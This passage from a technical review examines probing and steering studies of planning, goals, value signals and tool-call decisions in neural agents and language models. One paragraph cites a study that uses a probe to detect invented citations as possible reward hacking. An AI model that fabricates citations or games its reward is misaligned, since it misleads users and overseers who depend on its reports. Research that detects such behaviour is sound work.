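For box moves, editing channels worked only slightly better than editing along the probe's directions, and the margins of error overlap (±2.1 and ±2.5 points). The probe scores are also the best-case figures from 2024, which came from hard levels, whereas the 2025 study used medium levels unless otherwise stated. So there is little evidence that editing channels works better for boxes.

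The gap for agent moves is too large to dismiss in this way. Even the channels succeeded only about half the time. The researchers attribute this to including cases where the agent was pushing a box. The agent-movement channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing one.

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to the difference between predicting and causing. The probes gave weight to path channels but also to channels that only correlated with the plan. An edit along the probe's direction changes both, as steering along the discriminant did in the earlier two-neuron example.

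### From channels to a planning algorithm

Once the researchers knew which channels held the plan, they could study the fixed weights between those channels to see how the network builds it. In a convolutional network, these weights form small grids called kernels. A 3×3 kernel determines how an activation at one square affects that square and its eight neighbours in the next round of computation.

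Suppose a box has to move right along a corridor to reach a target. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets first activate a "right" channel near both ends of the route. Other kernels connect "right" channels at neighbouring squares, so activation spreads forwards from the box and backwards from the target until it meets in between. Weaker kernels connect channels for different directions, so the route can turn.

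If a route runs into a wall, the network produces a negative activation there. The same kernels spread it back along the route, cancelling the last few moves so that an alternative can develop. To test this, the researchers collected cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had faded next to a negative activation. Making the negative activation positive stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones.

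Short-term channels for different directions also inhibit each other at the same square. If down and right are equally good moves for a box, both routes start out active, but the slightly stronger one soon suppresses the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The sign of the difference between the two activations at the box's square determines which way the box will go, so this difference is close to a decision variable in the sense used here.

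The network normally chooses short routes because they connect first, but this variable doesn't measure route length. When the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target, it chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter.

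That may explain why Taufeeque and colleagues had failed in 2024 to find the value of each plan with a probe. The network seems to compare routes using the activations that represent them, without needing to store a separate score for each.

The algorithm also explained why the network failed on large boards. Activations along a route fade with distance, and the network had been trained only on small boards. It could originally solve one kind of zigzag level only up to 15 by 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, it could solve these levels up to 25 by 25.

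Bush and colleagues had already inferred from their probes that the network searches from both ends, but studying individual channels made it much easier to find the weights that carry out this search. A probe direction mixes many channels, and the network applies its nonlinear functions to each channel separately, so no single kernel passes the probe's score from one square to the next.

### How far the Sokoban result extends

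The plan can be read from single channels, but it is spread across many of them. Path channels make up more than half of the network's memory. The intervention scores are for groups of channels, so they don't show that changing one channel would usually be enough.

The labels also involve judgement. As a check, the researchers used a linear method to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's future moves. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 66.4% for box-movement channels, 50.8% for agent-movement channels, 48.0% for channels that combine directions and 40.2% for channels with no label. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because a linear prediction misses much of what the channels do, but the boundary between path channels and the rest is clearly not sharp.

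To rely less on hand labelling, the researchers also wrote a program that labels a channel if it predicts some type of move with an AUC above 0.95. Its labels for box and agent channels matched the hand labels with an F1 score of 73.7%. The program found 28 to 36 such channels in each of four more networks trained from different random starting points. All four had kernels that extend plans, and most showed clear inhibition between directions. This is good evidence that training reliably produces the same general solution, although the intervention scores come from only one network.

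Architecture probably has a large effect on whether individual channels or neurons represent plans. A convolutional network applies the same kernels at every square, so a channel that means "push right" at one square can mean the same everywhere on the board. A language model's residual stream has no such spatial layout, so there is less reason to expect plans in its individual neurons.

Probes can also decode plans from related networks. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of probe to new Sokoban agents that run their layers only once per move. At first, the probe recovered more of the upcoming moves from a four-layer agent than from a two-layer one. The two-layer agent caught up within a few moves, which fits the idea that it continues planning as it plays. The researchers didn't edit the decoded plans, so this part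 of their work doesn't test whether the agents use them.

Finding a plan with probes also seems to be easier than testing or explaining it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, without showing them the 2025 paper by Bush and colleagues. On average, the team recovered 75.8% of the paper's 11 main findings. It did better on the probing results than on the results about interventions or how plans develop, and it missed the finding that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends. The underlying models could have encountered the paper in training, but two other research systems built on the same models recovered no more than 19.2%, so any memory of the paper was not enough by itself to recover most of the findings.

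### A goal that one activation can move

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies how an agent represents a goal rather than a plan. The agent moves through mazes towards a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

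A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers found by eye that 11 of these channels track the location of the cheese. To test this, they replaced the channels' activations with those recorded in another maze and checked the agent's most likely action at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. This action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

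The researchers then removed the cheese and tried to direct the agent to each square in turn. In one version, they set a single activation in one channel to a high value at the position corresponding to the target square. In another, they set the activations at that position in all 11 channels to a smaller value. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each step along the direct route. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for one channel and 0.695 for all 11. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either method.

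These scores are not success rates. If the probability were 0.647 at every step, the agent would follow a ten-step route without deviating only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time at 0.695. Squares close to the route to the top-right corner were easier targets, so the edits worked best where the agent already tended to go.

A single activation can therefore have a large effect without containing the whole goal. The advantage of real cheese suggests that the network also tracks the cheese through activations outside the 11 channels.

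Mini and colleagues also tried a single direction across the whole layer, which they computed by taking the layer's activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting its activations in the same maze without cheese. Subtracting this "cheese vector" from the activations while the agent ran made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect, perhaps because the network already registered the cheese as strongly as it could. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the original maze, so it seems to represent cheese at a particular place rather than a general preference for cheese.

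The location of the cheese is an input to the agent's choice, like the offer values in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex. It isn't the decision variable, since the agent can register the cheese and still go to the corner.

### Artificial agents on the random-dot task

The closest comparison with the monkey experiments comes from Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*. They trained agents to watch moving dots and respond "left", "right" or "wait", rewarding correct answers. In each agent, 64 units receive the last four frames and feed 128 recurrent units, which can carry information forward in time. They treated the two groups as rough counterparts of MT, which registers motion, and LIP, which accumulates it.

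Like monkeys, the agents were faster and more accurate when the motion was stronger. In the first group, 75% of units had sustained responses that varied with motion strength. In the recurrent group, the activity of 72.9% of units changed at a rate related to motion strength, and some units seemed to reach a threshold just before the agent responded.

The second figure is weaker evidence of accumulation than it appears, because the researchers measured the change in activity only from the start of the motion to its first full step. A unit that just registered that step would also qualify. The agents' accuracy is also inconclusive. They were right on 93.3% of trials, above the 80.3% that the researchers calculated as the maximum possible from a single sample of motion. But agents trained without recurrent units also exceeded 80.3%, apparently by waiting for one unusually strong sample.

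The best evidence for accumulation in the recurrent agents is that their activity rose gradually just before a response, while activity in the other agents jumped at the last moment. This difference also shows that two agents can behave similarly while using different mechanisms.

To follow individual decisions, the researchers trained a logistic regression on all 128 recurrent units at the moment of response and applied it to earlier moments, much as Peixoto and colleagues did with monkeys. They counted a change of mind when the decoded value first strongly favoured the option the agent later rejected. As in the monkeys, these changes were more common with weak motion and more often corrected an error than introduced one.

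The sizes of the decoded values are harder to compare. To count as a change of mind, the value had to move at least 10 units past its starting level towards the rejected option. A 10-unit change in log odds multiplies the odds by about 22,000, while in the monkey experiment a value of 3 meant a 95% chance of the predicted choice. Wispinski and colleagues note that their agents have no built-in neural or motor noise and vary much less than animals do, which may explain why the decoded values are so large.

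In another version of the task, the agents controlled a simulated arm, and the researchers compared them with 13 people. Just before the arm touched a target, the researchers read the agents' estimate of their future reward from the network's output. These estimates followed a pattern similar to the people's confidence ratings. The researchers needed no probe for this comparison because the network computes the estimate as part of its training.

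Wispinski and colleagues didn't edit the activations of their trained agents, so it isn't known whether the units that build up before a response determine the choice. Katz and colleagues had to inject muscimol to test the same question in LIP. In the trained agents, a researcher could set the recurrent units to zero, one at a time or together, and count how many choices change.

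## Do a few neurons carry value in language models?

A probe can predict whether a language model will solve a problem from about 1% of the numbers in one layer, and setting those numbers to zero badly damages the model's reasoning. Neither result is good evidence that a few neurons carry the model's estimate of its chances. A signal spread through the whole layer could also be readable from 1% of the numbers, and setting them to zero could damage reasoning even if they don't encode value. Whether the signal looks sparse also depends on which set of numbers the researcher counts.

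### Selective units are often dispensable

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether image classifiers depend most on the units that respond to one class. They scored each unit's selectivity as

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ₂ is its average for all the others. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that is active for only a single class scores 1. They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network became.

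In a network that read handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity barely predicted the damage from removing it (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a network that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. Mutual information, which is also high for units that distinguish several classes, gave similar results.

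Later work qualified this finding. Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that removing one unit can badly impair recognition of particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) found that penalizing selectivity during training could greatly reduce it with little loss in performance, while encouraging it made networks perform worse. A selective unit can therefore matter for the class it responds to, but a network doesn't need very selective units to perform well.

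Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to look for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to detect broad properties of a text, such as whether it was Python code. In the early layers, the models represented compound words such as "social security" through combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but some features split into finer ones as models grew, and many didn't change with size.

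Gurnee and colleagues warn that the choice of examples affects what a neuron seems to detect. If a dataset contains only people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political will look like a detector of politicians. The features they studied described the text or the people in it, so the results don't settle whether single neurons represent a model's prospects or options.

### Predicting success from 1% of a layer

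In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for the value of the model's current state, which is the expected reward from that point on. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, this value is the chance that the model will answer correctly. Like the Sokoban agent's estimate of how well a game will go, it applies to the whole situation, so it wouldn't select the next step by itself.

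They trained a probe by temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The probe assigns a number V(s) to each state s, and each step of the answer then gives an error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ discounts later rewards, though its value of 0.99999 made almost no difference. If the model makes an unexpected breakthrough, the next state has a higher value and δ is positive. Training shrinks these errors by correcting earlier estimates using later ones, which draw on more of the answer.

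The probe had two layers. Its inputs were the coordinates of the residual stream at one layer of the model, which fed into 1,024 nonlinear hidden units. After training the probe, the researchers ranked the inputs by the total size of their outgoing weights and removed the lowest-ranked. They tested the probe just after the model had processed the question, before it began to answer.

The AUC stayed roughly level even after Xu and colleagues removed 99% of the inputs, which leaves about 36 of the 3,584 residual stream coordinates in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern held on tests of maths, science, coding and instruction-following, and in Llama and Phi models. They call the remaining coordinates "value neurons" by analogy with the brain cells described earlier, but say that the analogy does not establish a biological correspondence.

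*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) explains that a probe trained with squared error can at best give the average success rate over all the texts that produce the same activations. This average equals the true value only if the activations keep everything in the text that is relevant to the outcome. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model computes this value or the probe works it out from other information in the activations.

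### Why a flat curve doesn't prove a sparse code

The AUC would also stay level if the signal were spread evenly across the coordinates. Suppose that each of the 3,584 coordinates predicts success with an AUC of 0.59, and that the noise in every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.2. Under the Gaussian formulas above, averaging all of them gives an AUC of 0.70, and averaging any 36 gives 0.69. Removing 99% of the inputs lowers the AUC by only about 0.01, even though no coordinate is more informative than another. To establish that the signal is concentrated, researchers also need to show that new probes do clearly worse when trained on random sets of 36 coordinates, or on the removed 99%.

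The probe is also nonlinear, so it could predict success from a few inputs even if individual inputs don't carry value on their own. With 36 inputs, it still has about 37,000 weights between the inputs and the hidden units, and it can combine 630 pairs of coordinates. As in the exclusive-or example, two coordinates could each have an AUC of 0.5 and still predict success together. Measuring the AUC of each coordinate alone would be a fairer test of a single-neuron code.

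Xu and colleagues compared their value neurons with simpler predictors, including a linear probe on the whole layer and the length of the question. These are the AUCs on MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems:

| Model | Value neurons | Linear probe, all coordinates | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
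| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

For the Qwen model, question length scored higher than the value neurons, and did so again on ARC, a set of science questions (0.65 against 0.63). Averaged over all four models and both tests, the value neurons scored 0.67, question length 0.62 and the full linear probe 0.60. The value neurons' scores come from layers 2 to 4, where the model can have done little processing of the problem, so much of what the probe reads may be simple properties of the question.

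The differences are also uncertain. The researchers trained on 80% of the data, which leaves only 100 MATH500 problems for testing. They reported the value neurons' AUC at the best of 15 pruning levels, which would inflate the score if they chose the level on the test problems. The value neurons are a subset of the coordinates the linear probe received, so their advantage can't come from extra information. It may come from the nonlinear layer, the training method or reduced overfitting.

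Two further results suggest that the probe detects more than question length. Xu and colleagues trained a value probe on MATH500 and tested it without retraining on GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems. Its AUC was 0.692, compared with 0.661 for question length. At the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8 in four models, but by then the text contains the whole solution, so the probe might be detecting signs of a good or bad answer.

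Fixing the required margin in advance would make the comparison stricter. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) did this for a probe that detects invented citations. Under its pre-registered plan, the signal could count as fabrication only if the probe beat another trained on question difficulty. A similar rule could require value neurons to predict success among questions of equal length and similar topic.

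### The "dopamine neurons"

In animals, many dopamine cells fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Xu and colleagues looked for a counterpart by training a second probe to predict δ for each paragraph of an answer. They estimated the true values by sampling, and kept only the paragraphs where δ was above 0.3 or below −0.3. This probe also kept most of its performance when they removed most of its inputs.

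That performance was modest. In the 7B Qwen model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.281 over all layers. With other cut-offs for δ, it ranged from 0.152 to 0.267. The researchers also show examples in which one coordinate in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake, but a few selected answers don't establish how reliably one coordinate tracks δ.

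The signal is still useful for guiding a search. The model wrote four versions of the next part of its answer, the researchers kept the one with the highest probe score, and the model continued from there. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 67.3% when they chose by the model's own estimate that each version was correct, and 66.1% when they chose at random. Because the search procedure acts on the probe's score, the gain doesn't show that the model uses the signal when it writes without the search.

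### What happens without the value neurons

The strongest evidence comes from ablation. When Xu and colleagues set the value neurons to zero, the 7B model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to 20.3% on average. Removing random neurons left it at 74.6%. The model could still recall facts, so the damage wasn't general.

This shows that the model depends on these coordinates when it reasons, which we would not expect if their signal were only redundant, but it doesn't show that they represent value. If the ablation had lowered the model's estimate of its chances, we might expect the model to abandon its approach, check its work or report less confidence. But wrong answers could come from any damage to the steps of the calculation. A better test would be to shift the coordinates up or down by small amounts and see whether the model's confidence changes while its ability stays the same. Xu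 and colleagues suggest steering the coordinates as a next step.

Intact factual recall doesn't rule out general damage, because recall takes fewer steps. If an ablation caused an error in 1% of steps, the model would still get 99% of one-step answers right, but only 37% of answers that needed 100 correct steps in a row. Two ablations are more convincing if each spares the ability that the other impairs. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model was asked why an old rubber band behaves differently. Removing "language neurons" introduced grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while removing "physical reasoning neurons" made the physics wrong but left the grammar intact. This is only one example, but general damage would not easily explain both results. The equivalent for value would be an ablation that impairs the model's estimate of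 success but leaves its reasoning intact.

Another possible explanation is the size of the activations. Some coordinates of the residual stream have far larger values than the rest, and transformers divide the vector by its overall size before passing it to each module. If the removed coordinates made up three quarters of the vector's squared length, removing them would double every other coordinate that the next module receives. This would disrupt the model whatever the removed coordinates represented.

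Xu and colleagues tested this in layer 2 of the 7B model by also removing four kinds of component that earlier research had identified as unusually large or influential. The table gives the accuracy on three tests:

| Removed | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2% | 93.0% | 82.2% |
| Massive activations | 76.0% | 91.6% | 83.0% |
| Super weights | 74.6% | 91.2% | 80.4% |
| Rogue dimensions | 65.8% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
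| Attention sink | 73.2% | 93.0% | 81.6% |
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 52.8% | 66.2% |

The value neurons clearly mattered more than any of these. But this result comes from one layer of one model, and Xu and colleagues still list large activations as a possible confound, along with the stability of the probe when the model answers the same questions again. A more direct control would remove random coordinates that match the value neurons in number and activation size.

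Replacing activations with zero may also exaggerate the damage. Morcos and colleagues found that zero did less damage than a unit's average in their image classifiers, but those networks turn every negative activation into zero, so zero is a common value there. A residual-stream coordinate may almost never be near zero, in which case replacing it with its average would do less damage.

The value neurons are partly the same before and after reinforcement learning. With 1% of coordinates kept, the original Qwen 2.5 7B and a version trained to solve maths problems shared about 16 of 36 (an intersection over union of 0.283), where chance would give fewer than one. This suggests that the reward training didn't create them. The overlap isn't evidence against the size explanation, because unusually large coordinates could also persist through further training.

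Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of these results, but they don't give its findings.

### A stricter test of "hallucination neurons"

A similar claim about hallucination, in which a language model states something false or unsupported, has been tested more thoroughly. Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a tiny share of neurons predicts when a model will hallucinate. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models, using neurons inside the feed-forward modules. They asked each model every question ten times and kept only the questions that it got right every time or wrong every time.

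An L1 probe selected two to nine of 348,160 neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.974 on biomedical questions with eight neurons, 0.811 on trivia with nine, and 0.628 on questions from web searches with four. These figures exclude questions with mixed results, which makes the task easier, so the AUCs would probably be lower on ordinary questions.

The predictive result therefore replicated, but the neurons the probe selected were not unique. Of the 22 neurons that the researchers checked in Gemma, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and discard the others, and small changes in the data can alter which one it keeps. When the researchers refitted the probe on resampled data, the average overlap between the sets of selected neurons was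 between 0.45 and 0.69. The neurons that an L2 probe weighted most heavily included at most a quarter of those the L1 probe had selected.

Removing the nine trivia neurons caused a small but statistically significant drop in Gemma's accuracy, from 49.6% to 47.2%. But removing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half the drop was not specific to the chosen neurons. Cavus and colleagues conclude that a sparse set of neurons can predict and affect a behaviour without being the only place where the model stores the relevant information. The same checks would be informative for value neurons, especially retraining the probe on resampled problems to see which coordinates it selects again.

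### The choice of basis

Counting neurons requires a basis, which is the set of axes along which we measure the activations. In the residual stream, the standard axes are largely a matter of convention. Let h be the activation vector, let W be the weights of a later module that reads it, and let R be any rotation. If we rotate the vector to Rh and change the weights to WR⁻¹, the module receives

WR⁻¹ · Rh = Wh

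which is what it received before. If we also rotate everything that writes to the stream, the model behaves the same (apart from some details of how it rescales the vector). But suppose one coordinate originally held the value signal. After a random rotation of 3,584 coordinates, the signal is spread over all of them, and a typical coordinate holds about a sixtieth of it. A one-neuron code has become a distributed one without any change in the computation.

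Researchers can't rotate the axes as freely inside a feed-forward module, because of the nonlinear function described earlier. They call such axes a privileged basis. Xu and colleagues' value neurons are residual-stream coordinates, where there is less reason to expect a sparse code. The result is still possible, because quirks of training can make some coordinates special, and the rogue dimensions suggest that they do. A simple check would be to randomly rotate the recorded activations, then train and prune the probe again. If 1% of the rotated coordinates predicted success equally well, the original coordinates would not be special.

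Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show how much the basis can matter. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", and measured the logit difference between "are" and "is". They then searched for a circuit, a small set of units that could preserve this difference when they replaced every other unit's activation with its average. Its faithfulness is

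(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m is the average logit difference with only the circuit intact, with no units intact, or with the whole model intact. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full difference.

The researchers needed about 100 times fewer units when they counted neurons inside the feed-forward modules than when they counted coordinates of the modules' outputs. The computation was the same in both cases, because the outputs are weighted sums of those neurons' activations. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness.

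A single neuron can sometimes control an answer in this basis. Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by different amounts between 0 and 2. For most of the questions, some multiplier switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that the neuron influences which answer the model chooses. But the neuron seems to promote naming a capital, which is different from estimating how good an answer is.

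Confidence in the next word is also different from expected success. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) described single "entropy neurons" in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. These neurons scale all the logits down together, which makes the model less certain but leaves the order of the options nearly unchanged. Such a neuron can strongly affect confidence without being the variable that determines which option the model picks.

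### Do sparse autoencoders find a better basis?

Researchers can also learn a new basis with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The amount of each direction is called a feature, and ideally each feature corresponds to one concept. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, used SAEs to find features in Llama 3 70B that resemble prediction errors. Others describe reward with a single direction. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports nearly opposite vectors for positive and negative reward, whose effects appear even before the reward training. A reward signal can therefore look like a set of neurons, a few SAE features or one direction, depending on the method.

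If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, they should make good inputs for a probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five kinds of probe trained on the model's ordinary activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

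To avoid reporting the best of many test scores, they chose the best method for each task on validation data and tested only that one. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than when SAE probes were excluded. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when training data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did worse on average when some labels were wrong or the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts.

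The strength of the ordinary probes made a large difference to how often SAE probes won:

| SAE probe's input | Ordinary probe's input | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value of each feature over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two inputs above | Better of the last token and a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

In the middle row, the SAE probe had access to the whole text and the competing method to only one token. More than half of the SAE probe's apparent success disappeared when both had access to the whole text.

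Probes with 128 features also outperformed probes with 16, so even in a basis designed to be sparse, many of these concepts were spread over more than a few features. A single feature can also be narrower than the concept it appears to represent. One feature identified English text containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations.

Restricting a probe to a few features can still help when the labels are unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 examples from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the majority verdict differed from 25% of the original labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a probe using one SAE feature matched the majority verdict more often than a probe using 128, which matched it more often than logistic regression on the ordinary activations. A sparse probe has fewer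 weights to adjust, so it has less freedom to learn the mistakes in its training labels.

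## Can one direction read and change a language agent's choices?

In several language models, adding one direction to the activations can change whether the model calls a tool or answers directly, or which of two tasks it chooses. The effect is usually weaker on prompts unlike those used to find the direction, and a direction that predicts choices well may not change them. For pain and pleasure, a probe with a perfect score reveals very little about how the model chooses.

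### Reading the decision to call a tool

An agent that can search the web or run code must decide, for each request, whether to call a tool or answer directly. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether this decision can be read before a model starts to reason in writing. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL, and recorded whether each model called a tool. They trained logistic regressions to predict that choice from the residual stream just before the first word of reasoning.

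In five-fold cross-validation, the AUC at the best layer was above 0.90 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUC fell early in the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction agreed with the final one more than 80% of the time.

The researchers did not compare the probe with a classifier that saw only the text, and the text may be enough to predict many of these decisions. For example, the list of available tools in When2Call is sometimes empty, and the BFCL set combines requests that match an available tool with requests that match none. A high AUC before the reasoning therefore shows that the relevant information is readable early, but not that the model has already decided.

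To test whether the signal affects the decision, the researchers steered along the difference of means between calls and direct answers, not the probe's weights. They added or subtracted α times this difference while the model read the prompt and wrote its answer. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the highest strength, with 100 held-out requests per cell:

| Model and test | From no call to call | From call to no call |
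|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance. But the effect required adding a very large multiple of the average difference between the two kinds of case. This multiple, α, went up to 12, or 30 for GLM on BFCL. At α = 4, only 3% to 16% of decisions changed.

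The written reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. When asked to play a song with only a volume control available, Qwen normally wrote that it couldn't. After steering, it wrote that setting the volume to 100 was the correct action. Plausible reasoning before a tool call is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning produced the call.

### A direction from one changed verb

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed by a single verb. Qwen3-8B tended to call a file-writing tool when asked to "write" a function and to reply in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They kept 500 pairs in which changing the verb changed the decision, and averaged the difference in activations over 300 of them. Because the rest of the prompt was identical, the programming task and the list of tools don't contribute to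 this difference.

The researchers added or subtracted this vector once, at layer 24 and the last token of the prompt. They then tested it on the other 200 pairs and in new settings:

| Setting | Calls started by adding the vector | Calls stopped by subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out coding pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database and email pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Long telecom conversations | 70.0% | 36.7% |
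| Requests with no action verb | not tested | 93.1% |

The coding scores were perfect partly because the researchers selected pairs in which one word was enough to change the decision. For the other paired tasks, they also adjusted the vector's length using separate examples. The telecom conversations are a harder test, with thousands of tokens of context and at least 16 tools, and the researchers used the original vector for them without adjustment. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

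The method worked in six other models, but not equally well. In comparable multi-step tasks, adding the vector started a call in 92% of cases for a Mistral model but only 7.5% for Qwen3.5-4B.

The vector seems to be largely the reverse of a signal that suppresses tool calls. With neutral verbs such as "handle", Qwen3-8B's average probability of calling the tool was already 0.85, while verbs such as "discuss" lowered it to 0.004. The researchers broke the feed-forward modules' outputs into learned features and removed the five that pushed hardest against a call, which raised the call rate on "discuss"-type prompts to 25.5%. These features are therefore part of the cause, but most of the decisions didn't change without them. A single vector can summarise the decision at one layer even if many components produce it.

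### Adding a direction or fixing the projection

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found a direction without labelling any decisions. In many models, every tool call starts with the same special token, so the probability of that token is a quick estimate of how likely a call is. The researchers ranked a few thousand questions by this probability, then computed the direction as the average activation for the top tenth minus the average for the bottom tenth.

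Qwen3-4B called a tool on 7% of test questions. Adding twice the vector raised this to 82%, and subtracting twice the vector lowered it to 0%. In four other models, the same changes moved the rate between 0% and 100%. When Qwen could run real searches, steering raised its accuracy on obscure factual questions from 29% to 56%, using about 1.1 searches per question.

Adding a vector v shifts every question by the same amount and preserves the differences between them. The researchers also tried giving every question the same projection c:

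h′ = h + (c − v̂ᵀh)v̂

Here h is the activation vector and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. If this projection were the whole decision variable, changing c should be enough to move the call rate across its full range. The results differed between the two models they tested:

| Projection fixed at | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Not fixed | 5% | 37% |
| 2 standard deviations below average | 1% | 1% |
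| Average | 3% | 61% |
| 3 standard deviations above average | 16% | 100% |

Fixing the projection controlled the call rate almost completely in Gemma, but in Qwen it had much less effect than adding the vector. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's decision also depends on other features of the activations, which vary between questions.

But the two interventions probably also differed in size. In a normal distribution, the averages of the top and bottom tenths are 3.5 standard deviations apart. If the projections are roughly normal and rank the questions in the same order as the call probabilities, adding v twice shifts each question by about 7 standard deviations. The highest fixed value was only 3 standard deviations above the average. So Qwen's 16% is weak evidence that one number can't control the decision, and the researchers would need to test higher fixed values to find out.

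In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma. Before, the model searched for 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 69% of questions about well-known ones. Afterwards, the rates were 99% and 97%. They conclude that information about which questions need a search reaches the decision through this direction. This may be right, but when both rates are close to 100%, there is little room for a difference between them. Fixing the projection at a value that gives a search rate near 50% would be a better test.

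### Why the decision appears early or late

In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), the decision became readable much later. Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model began to reason, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that saw only the text. This gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

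The timing probably differs partly because the prompt reveals more about the decision in the tool-calling tests than in the conversations. In the tool-calling tests, whether a suitable tool is available may settle many cases. In the conversations, the model has to judge whether someone has made a mistake or left out something important, and the text-only score suggests that no simple cue predicts its decision.

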